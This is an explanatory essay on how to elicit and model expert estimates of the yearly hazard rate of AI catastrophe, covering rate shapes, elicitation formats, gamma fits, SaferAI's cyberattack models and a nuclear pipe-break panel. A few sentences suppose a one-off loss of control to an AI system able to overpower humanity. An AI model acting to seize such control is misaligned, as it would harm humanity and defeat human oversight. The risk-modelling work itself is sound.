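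An elicitor can ask for a rate at several levels of capability. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts estimate the parameters of a risk scenario at each level, because the relation between capability and risk is too complicated to write down as a formula. Anyone can then test a new model and look up the corresponding risk. Parry and colleagues obtained a simple version of this mapping. Their forecasters gave a median yearly risk of 0.3% if 5% of novices with LLMs succeeded in a repeat of the trial, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did. Each extra percentage point of success added a little over 0.02 percentage points to the risk.

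### Four shapes for the rate

The simplest assumption is a **fixed unknown rate**. If f(λ) is the expert's distribution over the rate, the probability of at least one catastrophe in T years is

P(T) = 1 − ∫ exp(−λT) f(λ) dλ

If the rate λ is known and constant, the probability of at least one catastrophe in a period of length T is 1 − exp(−λT). The probability of survival then falls exponentially with T, as in the basic model in Sandberg's *Survivorship curves and existential risk* (2017). A constant rate suits dangers that recur under roughly stable conditions, such as malicious people misusing AI systems that have been on the market for some time.

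A **changing rate** is more realistic when capabilities or safeguards are changing. If λ(t) is the rate at time t, then

P(T) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt)

The integral is the area under the curve of the rate. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) calls this area cumulative risk and shows that humanity has some chance of never suffering a catastrophe only if it stays finite over an unlimited future. A constant rate of 1% a year makes catastrophe certain eventually. If the rate instead starts at 1% a year and falls continuously at 10% a year, the area is 0.01/0.10 = 0.1, and the probability that the catastrophe ever happens is 9.5%. In the paper's economic model, the rate can rise and then fall, because people adopt risky technologies while poor and spend more on safety once rich.

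An expert could derive such a curve from the mapping in the biological survey. The forecasters expected 7% of novices with LLMs to succeed if somebody repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. A straight line through the survey's first two points gives a rate of about 0.34% a year at 7% success and 0.42% at 11%. The expert then makes separate claims about how fast capability grows and how much danger it brings, and other people can check or dispute each one.

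A **one-off risk** belongs to a single transition, such as the first time anybody builds an AI system capable of overpowering humanity. Let F(T) be the probability that the transition happens within T years, and let q be the probability that it ends in catastrophe if it happens. Then

P(T) = q × F(T)

provided that q does not depend on the date and that any catastrophe follows promptly. The total can never exceed q, however long the horizon.

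In a **mixture with zero**, the expert thinks the danger may not exist at all. If π is the probability that the rate is zero, and λ is the rate otherwise, then

P(T) = (1 − π) × (1 − exp(−λT))

This fits an expert who suspects that today's kind of AI could never cause a catastrophe of the stated size. The elicitor has to ask about π separately, because a bell curve on a logarithmic scale includes tiny rates but never a rate of zero.

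*Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, lists three routes from AI to a global catastrophe, and the hazard rate changes differently over time for each. The danger from the use of AI in war recurs every year and rises and falls with international tension. When AI speeds up other sciences faster than governments can adapt, the rate rises until they catch up. Loss of control over a general AI with superhuman abilities is the clearest candidate for a one-off risk, although it could recur if every new generation of systems brought the same danger. If an elicitor asks for a single AI hazard rate, an expert who takes all three routes seriously has to average over three different patterns.

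### How much the shape can matter

Suppose an expert gives a 5% probability of catastrophe within ten years. The table extends that estimate to fifty years under different assumptions about how the hazard rate changes over time. The fixed-rate case uses a single known rate to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Shape | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | In years 11–20, if the first ten are quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
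| Fixed rate | 5% | 23% | 5% |
| Rate doubles every ten years | 5% | 80% | 9.8% |
| Rate halves every ten years | 5% | 9.5% | 2.5% |
| One-off transition, certain to come in the first ten years | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| 90% probability of a zero rate, otherwise 6.9% a year | 5% | 9.7% | 2.6% |

The fifty-year probability ranges from 5% to 80% for the same expert number, a sixteenfold difference that depends only on how the rate is assumed to change over time. Doubling the expert's number has a smaller effect. If the expert had said 10% instead of 5%, a fixed rate would give 41% over fifty years, which is less than double the fixed-rate result for 5%.

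The halving rate and the mixture give probabilities that never differ by more than a quarter of a percentage point at any horizon, so asking for event probabilities at more dates would not reveal which one the expert believes. But if the rate is halving because of work on safeguards, stopping that work would be dangerous. Under the mixture, the danger either exists or doesn't, and years without a catastrophe change only the expert's opinion about whether it does. If a first catastrophe happened and left most people alive, an expert who believed the mixture would conclude that the rate had been 6.9% a year all along, while one who believed in the halving rate would still put it below 1%. The elicitor therefore has to ask why the expert expects the risk to fall.

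Sepulveda-Jimenez found the same sensitivity in a study of whether civilisation will suffer an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years, a question he calls deliberately ill-posed. He fitted three models to the tournament's forecasts of extinction by 2100. In the first, civilisation goes through a temporary period of high danger. In the second, it moves through a series of stages with competing risks. In the third, the hazard rate depends on how technological capability and governance develop. The median probability of collapse ranged from about 1% to about 49%, and almost all of this spread came from the choice of model. The forecasts barely changed the models' prior assumptions, so more forecasts of the same kind would probably not settle which model is right.

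Historians can sometimes learn from the record how a hazard rate changes over time. An analysis of hundreds of pre-modern societies, announced by Washington State University, found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply over its first two centuries. The risk then stayed roughly constant, according to a passage from the study quoted on the website Resilience. The researchers had hundreds of endings to count, but there is no such record for AI, and the way risk changes as a state ages is a poor guide to how it changes as a technology ages. Estimates of how the rate of AI catastrophe changes therefore have to rest on an argument about how the catastrophe would happen.

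### If most of the risk is one-off

Many people who worry about AI expect the danger to come once rather than return every year. They think somebody will build a system that could take control from humanity, and things will then either go well or badly. If they are right, a yearly rate appears to describe nothing real. A person about to have an operation with a 5% risk of death would learn nothing useful from an annual rate of death by surgery.

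Mathematically, the one-off risk still has a yearly rate. If f(t) is the probability per year that the transition happens at time t, the rate is

h(t) = q × f(t) / (1 − q × F(t))

Suppose q is 10% and the transition is equally likely to come at any time in the next twenty years. The rate is then about 0.5% a year for twenty years and zero afterwards. If new results convince the expert that the transition will come within five years, the rate rises to about 2% a year, although the expert thinks the system is as dangerous as before and the total risk is still 10%. A delay would lower the rate, and a regulator could mistake the drop for an effect of better safeguards. So the objection is right that a single yearly rate is misleading here, because it mixes the danger with the timing.

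The rates implied by the tournament's medians rise and then fall. This could be because experts expect a one-off transition at an uncertain date, or because they expect a recurring danger that safeguards slowly reduce. The medians therefore don't show how much of the risk experts regard as one-off.

With *piecewise rates*, the expert gives one yearly rate for the period before advanced systems arrive, another for the transition and a third for the years after. The elicitor multiplies each rate by its duration and adds the results. This is reasonable if the transition lasts a decade, during which companies introduce many dangerous systems and governments gradually learn to control them. It is much less helpful if the transition lasts a month. A 10% risk spread over one month corresponds to a rate of 126% a year, which is hard to judge intuitively. The expert will probably think of the 10%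 first and convert it, in which case the rate adds nothing. The expert also has to say when each stage begins, which may be the most uncertain part of the forecast.

A rate *per deployment* or *per new system* separates how dangerous each system is from when it arrives, which a yearly rate cannot do for a one-off risk. If each new system has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, and the results are independent, the probability after n systems is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.1% and 20 new systems a year, this is 2% in a year and 18% in a decade. Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss a similar "Russian roulette" model, in which each step in developing a technology is an experiment with some risk of catastrophe. Faster development brings the experiments forward without changing the probability that one of them eventually goes wrong, but stopping before the most advanced experiments reduces that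 probability.

AI systems do not all add the same amount of risk. The fiftieth chatbot of a familiar kind may add almost none, while the first system of a new kind may bring nearly all of it, so an average over both would describe neither accurately. Systems that rely on the same safety method also share its flaws, so treating 200 systems as 200 independent trials would overstate the total risk. Systems are also hard to count, since a company may release a minor update every few weeks and run millions of copies of each version. A rate per new system works best for fairly similar products that fail independently, which probably describes lesser accidents better than a takeover.

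The elicitor can also drop the rate for this part of the risk and ask *conditional questions* about when the transition will come and how probable catastrophe is if it does. This is the most accurate way to represent a one-off risk, and it lets two experts find out whether they disagree about timing or about danger. However, the question about danger is still the direct probability question, with a condition added. There are no quiet years or earlier transitions to learn from, and a distribution over q has little use if there will only be one trial. Defining the transition is also difficult. LLMs passed the virology test years before most participants expected, and that was a clear condition with a numerical result, whereas people may never agree on the day when AI became capable of overpowering humanity.

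If an expert expects danger of both kinds, the elicitor can combine the two answers. If the ongoing danger and the transition are independent,

P(T) = 1 − exp(−λT) × (1 − q × F(T))

when λ is known. An expert might give 0.1% a year for the ongoing danger, a 60% probability that the transition comes within 25 years, and a 5% probability of catastrophe if it does. The ongoing danger contributes 2.5%, the transition contributes 3%, and the total is 5.4%. Only the 2.5% depends on the rate, so even a perfect estimate of λ would leave more than half of the total resting on a direct judgement about the transition. With an expert who puts nearly all the danger there, asking for a yearly rate achieves very little.

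## Asking for the distribution

For a danger that recurs from year to year, once the event and the conditions are settled, the elicitor has to turn an expert's opinion into a distribution over the rate. There is plenty of advice on how to do this, but little evidence to support it. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues) compares five protocols for health care alone. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 16 sets of guidelines and found full agreement on only a few points, such as breaking hard quantities into simpler ones, using five to ten experts, and having the experts give reasons.

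### Getting used to small numbers

Few people have much practice with probabilities below 1%, so a session should start with training. The expert might first check that 0.1% a year, once in 1,000 years on average, and a 9.5% probability per century all describe the same rate. They could then estimate some yearly frequencies the elicitor has looked up, such as that of large earthquakes, and see how far off they were. Bojke (2021), a report on elicitation for British health care, finds that repeated feedback makes people more accurate and less overconfident, while warning them about bias does very little. But practice on earthquakes may not help much with AI, because weather forecasters, who get prompt feedback, tend to be well calibrated about the weather without being better calibrated in general.

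The format in which people state a small probability can greatly change their estimate. The organisers of the 2022 tournament also surveyed 912 college graduates. Asked for percentages, the graduates gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, members of the same sample filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" after seeing ten reference probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

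The median for extinction had dropped by a factor of 750,000. As constant rates, the two answers are one extinction in about 1,500 years and one in about 1.2 billion years. The follow-up both changed the format and added the examples, so we can't tell which mattered more. A list that goes down to 1 in 10 million makes such numbers look like normal answers, just as percentages encourage answers between 1 and 99. Giving some respondents the same examples in percentages would separate the two effects. Experts who already had a considered view would presumably move less than the public did. Still, a sixfold shift would close the gap between the tournament's experts and superforecasters on AI catastrophe.

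A logarithmic scale gives each factor of ten the same amount of space, so 0.001% to 0.01% takes up as much room as 1% to 10%. On an ordinary scale from 0 to 10% a year, every rate below 0.1% would fall in the first hundredth of the line. The elicitor can label each mark both as a percentage and as "once in N years". The second label can mislead too, because some people take "once in 1,000 years" to mean that nothing will happen for centuries. People may also infer from the ends of the scale what a reasonable answer is, and Bojke notes that even arbitrary, irrelevant numbers influence people's estimates. The scale should therefore extend well beyond any likely answer in both directions, with no answer marked in advance.

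Asking for the same rate in both notations at different points in the session is also a useful check on how precise the expert's opinion is. If the answers differ by a factor of ten, the distribution should be at least that wide.

### The ends before the middle

The elicitor should ask for the lowest and highest plausible rates before asking for a middle value. Someone who has just said "about 0.1% a year" tends to stay close to that number and choose limits that are too narrow. Bojke gives the example of 80% ranges that contain the true value less than half the time.

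In a study by Soll and Klayman that Bojke describes, students were less overconfident when they gave a lowest value, a highest value and a median separately than when they gave an 80% range in one step. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues added a fourth step, in which epidemiologists and ecologists estimated how likely their range was to contain the true value and could then adjust the range. This widened the ranges further. Separate questions probably help because each one makes people think of reasons why the value might be that low or that high. When asking for a hazard rate, the elicitor can prompt those reasons directly, for example by asking what would have to be true of AI systems for the rate to be 3% a year.

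The elicitor can then get the rest of the distribution in either of two formats. In the quantile format, the elicitor fixes the probabilities and the expert supplies the rates, such as a rate they think is 95% likely to be too high. In the bin format, the elicitor fixes several ranges of rates and the expert divides 100% of the probability among them.

*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues) compared these formats in a series of surveys of 1,147 people. The surveys asked about ordinary quantities, such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate on a certain day. People's accuracy in the first survey correlated with their accuracy in the fifth at 0.58 when they gave quantiles and 0.26 when they used bins. Accuracy in the three surveys in between explained 66% of the differences between people when they gave quantiles, but only 17% when they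 used bins.

Quantiles therefore seem better for identifying good forecasters. That doesn't mean they represent people's beliefs more faithfully, and part of the gap may be due to the two formats' different scoring rules. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, poor forecasters who put extreme probabilities on a single bin could get a perfect score by luck when the outcome was surprising. Some people gave quantiles in the wrong order, which software could easily catch.

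For hazard rates, the top bin can also hide the differences that matter most. A bin labelled "above 1% a year" covers both 2% and 50%, which have very different consequences.

Garthwaite, Kadane and O'Hagan (2005) define a successful elicitation as one that faithfully represents the expert's opinion, whether or not the opinion is true. Faithfulness is hard to test for any format, because the only way to find out the expert's opinion is to elicit it.

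The experiments in Bojke's report avoid this problem by controlling what the participants know. Students with a health background at the University of York played doctors. Each simulated day, they gave one of two pills to between 6 and 13 patients and saw how many recovered. They then gave a distribution for the proportion of all patients whom the better pill would cure. Since the students knew nothing else about the pills, the experimenters could calculate the distribution each student should have given.

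One experiment, described in *Design of the experiments*, compared bins with a quantile method called bisection. A student using bisection first named a value that the true proportion was equally likely to be above or below, and then split each half in the same way. With bins, the student placed chips on a chart. A program then put the answers into words, such as "a 28% probability that the proportion is between 40 and 50", and let the student revise them. Every student used both methods twice, once after 25 days of fairly steady results and once after 10 days of erratic ones.

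Another experiment tested extrapolation. Some students saw a population in which four-fifths of the patients belonged to a group with a 35% recovery rate and the rest to a group with a 65% rate. They then had to judge a population with equal numbers from each group, which raises the overall recovery rate from 41% to 50%. AI experts face a much harder version of this task when they judge future systems from present ones.

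Bojke and colleagues conclude from these experiments and from literature reviews that almost every choice of method lacks empirical support. Their recommendations allow different methods in different settings. The best reason to use quantiles for hazard rates is therefore the practical one that they easily cover many factors of ten.

### Fitting curves for two experts

A few percentiles don't make a complete distribution, so the elicitor fits a curve through them. Suppose that expert A gives a median rate of 0.7% a year and a 95th percentile of 3%. Expert B thinks the danger is probably negligible but might be serious, and gives a median of about 0.006% and a 95th percentile of about 6%. A *gamma distribution* is convenient for both, because it covers only positive rates and can put a great deal of probability close to zero. Its density is

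f(λ) = βᵅ λᵅ⁻¹ exp(−βλ) / Γ(α)

Here α is the shape and β is the rate parameter, which is measured in years and is distinct from the hazard rate λ. The gamma function Γ(α) keeps the total probability at one. The mean of the distribution is α/β.

Changing β multiplies every percentile by the same factor, so the ratio between two percentiles depends only on the shape, α. A's 95th percentile is 4.3 times its median, which matches a shape of 1, where the median is ln 2/β and the 95th percentile is ln 20/β. Setting ln 2/β equal to A's median of 0.7% gives a β of 99, which we round to 100. B's 95th percentile is about 1,000 times its median. A computer search shows that a shape of 0.1 gives a ratio of 978, which is close enough. The median is then 0.000593/β, so β is about 10.

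| Yearly rate | Expert A (shape 1, rate parameter 100) | Expert B (shape 0.1, rate parameter 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.05% | 1 in 170 trillion |
| 25th percentile | 0.29% | 1 in 17 million |
| Median | 0.69% | 0.0059% |
| 75th percentile | 1.4% | 0.35% |
| 95th percentile | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| 99th percentile | 4.6% | 16% |
| Mean | 1% | 1% |

A's median is more than a hundred times B's, but their means are the same, so both should say about 1% if asked directly for the probability of a catastrophe in the coming year.

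Next, the elicitor shows the experts what their curves imply. B may be surprised to have given a 5% probability to rates below one catastrophe in 170 trillion years, about 12,000 times the age of the universe. B never said this, but it follows from the formula for the curve. It doesn't matter for questions about this century, because a rate of 1 in 17 million is already effectively zero.

But B may mean that the danger might not exist, in which case a distribution that puts some probability on a hazard rate of exactly zero describes B's opinion better. Bojke mentions a similar approach in drug development, where experts first give the probability that a drug works and then a distribution for how well it works if it does.

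The upper end matters far more. B gives only a 17% probability to rates above 1% a year, but these rates contribute 93% of B's mean. The elicitor could also have fitted a bell curve on a logarithmic scale to the same answers. A's mean would still be about 1% a year, but B's would rise from 1% to 41%, because a bell curve with B's median and 95th percentile has a much longer upper tail. Its 99th percentile is about one catastrophe a year, compared with 16% a year for the gamma distribution. So when an expert is as unsure as B, the elicitor has to ask for another high percentile. If B finds 16% about right for the 99th percentile and one catastrophe a year absurd, the gamma distribution is the better fit.

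The expert then revises the answers. Bojke cites a study in which environmental science students became less overconfident after they looked for why their limits might be wrong and considered whether they would bet on them. B's curve puts a 2.4% probability on rates above 10% a year. The elicitor could ask whether B would rather win a prize if the rate is that high or if someone randomly draws the only red ball from an urn of 40. Nobody could settle such a bet, but it may help B notice if the number is wrong.

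Revision can also defeat the purpose of the exercise. An expert who came to the session believing the probability of catastrophe by 2100 was 5%, and then sees that their curve implies 30%, may adjust the curve until it gives 5%. The distribution then only restates their answer to the direct question. An elicitor can make this less likely by having the expert review the percentiles and the reasons for them before seeing any long-range probabilities.

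### Imagined records and imagined futures

The gamma distribution suggests other ways of asking. Suppose an expert's distribution for the hazard rate is gamma, with shape α and rate parameter β. If the hazard rate is constant and the expert sees n events in t years, their updated distribution is also gamma, with parameters α + n and β + t. So α acts like a count of events, and β like a number of years of observation. In 1967, the statistician Robert Winkler tried several methods of asking, including one that used imaginary past data and another that used imaginary future data.

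In the first of Winkler's methods, the expert names a past record that would be as informative as everything they know. A might choose one catastrophe in 100 years. But the curve a record leads to depends on what the person believed before seeing it. One catastrophe in 100 years leads to A's curve only if the person started out treating every factor of ten in the rate as equally likely. Someone who started out thinking all rates equally likely would reach the same curve after 100 years with no catastrophes. If B started out treating every factor of ten as equally likely, the record would have to be a tenth of a catastrophe in ten years, which is impossible to picture.

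Questions about imaginary future data are easier to understand. The elicitor asks for the expected rate now, and then for what it would be after ten more years with no catastrophe and no important change in AI or its safeguards. If the two answers are m₀ and m₁, and t is the number of quiet years, then

β = t / (m₀/m₁ − 1)

and α is m₀ times β. B's expected rate should fall from 1% to 0.5%, which gives a β of 10, while A's should fall only from 1% to 0.91%, which gives a β of 100. If A said 0.95% instead, β would be 190, so the method is unreliable for experts who would learn little from the imagined data. It works better as a check on a curve that the elicitor has already fitted. An expert who gave B's percentiles but says that ten quiet years would change nothing has contradicted themselves, or else has not accepted that the rate is fixed.

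### Whether to ask about rates at all

Nobody can observe a hazard rate, and statisticians disagree about whether to ask experts about unobservable quantities. *Experiences in Elicitation* (Kadane and Wolfson, 1998) discusses the choice between *structural* elicitation, which asks about the parameters of a model, and *predictive* elicitation, which asks about quantities that somebody could observe. Predictive questions don't require the expert to understand the model or believe that its parameters exist, and others can later compare the answers with events. Bojke and colleagues also favour asking about quantities that the expert might observe directly.

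For hazard rates, Bojke firmly favours indirect questions. The report calls hazards difficult concepts and suggests asking what proportion of patients will have had the event by some time, then converting the answer to a constant rate, as one can with any event probability. Bojke's searches found only one example, from engineering, of asking directly about the parameters of a hazard function. Singpurwalla proposed asking experts for the parameter that describes whether failures become more or less common with age. He thought the other parameter was too hard to interpret, so he replaced it with the median lifetime.

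The conversion is more useful for doctors than for AI experts. A doctor may be unsure whether 20% or 40% of patients will relapse within a year. Each proportion corresponds to a different rate, so a distribution over the proportion becomes a distribution over the rate. But a global catastrophe by 2036 is a single event, so an expert who may talk only about observable things can give only one probability for it. This is the same as asking the direct question, and one probability isn't enough to specify a gamma distribution, which has two parameters.

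Asking about successive periods can recover some of the missing information. In one of the studies that Bojke describes, experts first estimated how many patients would have the event within six months, and then how many of the rest would have it in the following six. Unlike separate estimates for six and twelve months, these answers can't contradict each other. An AI expert could give a probability for the next ten years, and another for the ten years after that if no catastrophe happens in the first ten. But a lower second answer would not show why the expert expects the risk to fall, so the elicitor still has to ask about the rate.

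The distinction between parameters and observable quantities can also be unclear. Garthwaite and colleagues point out that in a model with several levels, it is ambiguous where the model of the data ends and the expert's prior opinion begins. For example, the number of criminal groups that attack hospitals each year is a parameter in a model of cyber risk, but an intelligence agency could try to count those groups.

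Predictive questions are clearly better for lesser incidents that happen every year, because the expert can say how many to expect next year and anyone can count them. For the catastrophe itself, the answers to predictive questions yield a distribution over the rate only with a model. Asking about the rate is defensible in that case if the elicitor also translates the answers into events the expert can picture.

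### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, breaks the overall rate into parts instead of asking for it directly. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of attacks in which criminals or states use AI. In each model, the yearly rate of successful attacks is the number of attackers, multiplied by the attempts each makes per year and by the probability that an attempt succeeds. If 100 groups each made 20 attempts a year and 1% succeeded, there would be 20 successful attacks a year. Multiplying this rate by the damage per attack gives the expected yearly loss.

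The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts worked on just one of the nine models, in which a skilled criminal group attacks small and medium-sized businesses with ransomware. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, with each level represented by the hardest task an AI system could solve on a standard test. This came to 50 estimates per expert, each with a range and written reasons. To reduce the work, the team left out probabilities that were already at least 85% without AI.

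The sessions followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Each expert first worked alone. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, they gave the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence, between 50% and 100%, that the range contained the truth. Expert A, for example, could answer 0.05%, 3%, 0.7% and 90%. The experts then discussed their answers in an online workshop facilitated by superforecasters, and afterwards each gave a second set of estimates alone, with no requirement to agree.

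SaferAI then fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, to each probability. For quantities with no natural maximum, such as the number of attackers, it uses the related PERT distribution, which has a minimum a, a maximum b, a most likely value m and a mean of (a + 4m + b)/6. The team treats the expert's best guess as the most likely value, citing evidence that people tend to report it. That would not work for A or B, because a gamma distribution with a shape of 1 or less peaks at zero, so the most likely rate would be zero for both experts. Elicitors should therefore ask explicitly for the median hazard rate.

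The SaferAI method is also weak at estimating extreme damage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* warns that the ranges cover only uncertainty about average values, so the total is probably too low when rare attacks do much more damage than typical ones. It recommends modelling such extremes separately. This limitation is more serious for global catastrophes than for ransomware, because a global catastrophe is itself an extreme outcome.

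Even with this much structure, experts made mistakes. One gave a value with AI that was a third of the value without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of capability. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts showed little sign of widening their ranges when they disagreed with the group.

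Human experts would have taken far too long to make this many estimates for all nine models, so the team used language models for the rest. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas, each with a different background in cybersecurity. In the published instructions, they told Claude that it had been overconfident in the past and should not restrict itself to round numbers. Each persona answered once, because a second round had made little difference in early trials.

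On the ransomware model, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%. When the team combined all the estimates, the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times as large with the human experts' estimates as with the simulated ones. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, which may only mean that five personas of one model are less diverse than nine people. A hazard rate for catastrophe is more like a number of attackers than a probability of success, since it can vary by many orders of magnitude. Language models would therefore be least trustworthy for estimating hazard rates, which is where an elicitor needs their help most.

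SaferAI relied on human reviewers to catch bad numbers, and it tested one of them. The team replaced three of twelve baseline probabilities with false values, wrote convincing reasons for them, and warned the reviewer that the document might contain falsified figures. The team lowered one probability from 90% to 25%, for attackers succeeding in collecting confidential files, and the reviewer objected that this step would not be much of an obstacle. It raised the other two, and the reviewer thought both were a little high. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, who had been warned about false figures, in a field with plenty of real attacks to compare the numbers with. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

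### Pipe breaks in nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a problem closer to estimating the risk of AI catastrophe. Its rules required reactors to have enough emergency cooling to survive the sudden complete break of their largest pipe, an event engineers had never seen and thought extremely unlikely. To decide whether to relax the rules, the regulator needed to know how often pipes of each size would break. NUREG-1829 (2008) therefore asked a panel of 12 experts for yearly frequencies of breaks in six size categories. The experts gave answers for reactors aged 25, 40 and 60 years, so the study did not assume a constant rate.

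The experts compared pipe breaks with calculated base cases instead of estimating tiny frequencies directly. Four specialists first calculated how often breaks would happen in a few well-defined pipe systems. Two worked mainly from records of leaks and cracks, and two used computer models of how cracks grow. In individual interviews, the panel members then estimated how many times more or less often other breaks would happen than these base cases. For each ratio, an expert gave a middle value, a low value that the true ratio had a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that it had a 5% chance of exceeding. The analysts converted the ratios into frequencies and tested the effect of widening ranges that looked too narrow. Panel members largely agreed on what causes pipes to break, but agreed much less in their numerical estimates.

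Someone eliciting forecasts about AI could ask for ratios in the same way. The 2026 panel's forecasts for an AI incident that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage correspond to a rate of roughly 4% a year. If an expert thinks a global catastrophe is 10 to 1,000 times rarer, the implied rate is between 0.004% and 0.4% a year. Many people will find it easier to judge how much rarer a catastrophe is than to judge a rate like 0.004% a year, and as experience accumulates, a count of actual incidents can replace the forecast rate for the lesser incident. The ratio is much less well supported for AI than for pipes, because engineers know how small cracks become large ones and can test the process in a laboratory.

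## From a distribution over rates to an event probability

Once an expert has settled on a distribution over the rate, anyone can calculate the event probability for any date. The calculation is short, but people often skip it and use a single summary number from the distribution instead, which can make their answer several times too high or too low.

### The calculation for experts A and B

If the rate is fixed but unknown, the expert's probability of getting through T years without a catastrophe is the average of exp(−λT) over their distribution. Writing E for this average, the event probability is

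P(T) = 1 − E[exp(−λT)]

Insurers and demographers use the same construction. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) describes a clock that rings at a random rate that stays constant over time. The probability density of the first ring at time t is E[λ exp(−λt)], and integrating it from 0 to T gives the formula above.

For a gamma distribution with shape α and rate parameter β, the average has a simple form. Multiplying the gamma density by exp(−λT) merges the two exponentials into exp(−(β + T)λ). The result looks like another gamma density, with β + T in place of β, except that it begins with βᵅ where a proper density would have (β + T)ᵅ. Since a proper density adds up to one, the average must be βᵅ/(β + T)ᵅ, and so

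P(T) = 1 − (β/(β + T))ᵅ

Expert A's distribution has a shape of 1 and a rate parameter of 100 years, and expert B's has a shape of 0.1 and a rate parameter of 10 years. Both distributions have a mean of 1% a year. The table compares the two experts with someone who is certain that the rate is 1% a year.

| Belief about the rate | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
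| Certain that it is 1% a year | 0.995% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| Expert A | 0.99% | 9.1% | 50% | 91% |
| Expert B | 0.95% | 6.7% | 21% | 37% |

Asking about the coming year cannot distinguish A from B, because nobody can judge a probability to within 0.04 percentage points. Over a century, A puts the probability of a catastrophe at about 50% and B at about 20%. The difference is already visible over periods that governments plan for. Over 24 years, roughly the time to 2050, the probability is 21% if the rate is certain, 19% under A's distribution and 12% under B's.

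A's probability of getting through T years is 100/(100 + T), which is the same as 1/(1 + T/100). This curve is familiar from research on impatience. According to *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, Sozou considered an animal that stores food without knowing how fast other animals steal it. If the animal weights each possible rate of theft by its probability, the value of the stored food can fall along this kind of curve, steeply at first and then ever more slowly.

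### Why compounding a one-year probability goes wrong

The usual shortcut is to compound the expert's one-year probability. Compounding B's one-year probability of 0.95% over a hundred years gives 61%, almost three times the correct 21%.

Nuclear war is a common example. Commentators have taken expert estimates of about 1% for a war in the next year to imply more than 50% over the next hundred. This treats the estimate like the exactly measured bias of a coin. Compounding a probability of 5% a year gives a 0.6% probability of a century without a nuclear war. But an expert with a mean rate of 5% a year who is about as unsure as A (a gamma distribution with a shape of 1 and a rate parameter of 20) would give a probability of 17%. After 40 years without a nuclear war, this expert would expect a rate of only 1.7% a year, whereas compounding assumes they would still say 5%.

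The error is smaller with less alarming numbers, but it still matters. If an expert is certain that the rate is 1.4% a year, the probability of nuclear war within a century is 76%. If the expert's uncertainty about the rate follows a gamma distribution with the same mean (shape 0.85, rate parameter 60), the probability is 57%.

When an expert is uncertain about a fixed rate, using the mean rate always overstates the long-run probability of a catastrophe, because each increase in the rate adds less to that probability than the one before. Suppose an expert gives even odds to a rate of 2% a year and a rate of zero. The probability of a catastrophe within a century is 86% at the first rate and zero at the second, so the expert's probability is 43%. Using the mean rate of 1% would give 63%. Raising the rate from 1% to 2% adds 23 percentage points, while lowering it from 1% to zero removes 63.

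All of this assumes that the rate is fixed. If a new and unrelated danger replaced the old one every year, with a rate drawn afresh from B's distribution, the years would be independent and compounding would be correct. If this happened every ten years, B's probability for a century would be 50%, compared with 21% for a fixed rate. AI may be somewhere between a fixed rate and one that is regularly redrawn, since companies replace their systems every few months but often keep the same training methods and safeguards. The same answers about the rate are compatible with either assumption, so B also has to say which is closer to what they believe.

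The mistake can also be made in reverse. Converting B's 21% probability over a century into a constant rate gives 0.24% a year, about a quarter of B's mean rate for the coming year. If a forecaster was unsure of the rate, anyone who derives this year's risk from their long-range forecast may therefore understate it.

### A rate that seems to fall

Under a gamma distribution, the expected rate after T years without a catastrophe is α/(β + T). Over a century without one, A's expected rate falls from 1% a year to 0.5%, and B's falls from 1% to 0.09%. On a graph, B's forecasts would look like those of someone who expects rapid progress in safety, although B may expect none.

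Proschan (2000), in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, a reprint of a 1963 paper, found this effect in the times between air conditioning failures on a fleet of jets. When he pooled the records, the systems seemed to become less likely to fail the longer they ran. But within each aircraft, the failure rate was constant. The rates differed between aircraft, and those with higher rates dropped out of the pool sooner.

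In a hypothetical example, half the systems fail once in 50 hours on average and the other half once in 200 hours, so the pooled rate starts at 1.25% an hour. After 100 hours, more than four-fifths of the systems that have not failed are the more reliable type, so their pooled rate is 0.77% an hour, even though no individual system has improved.

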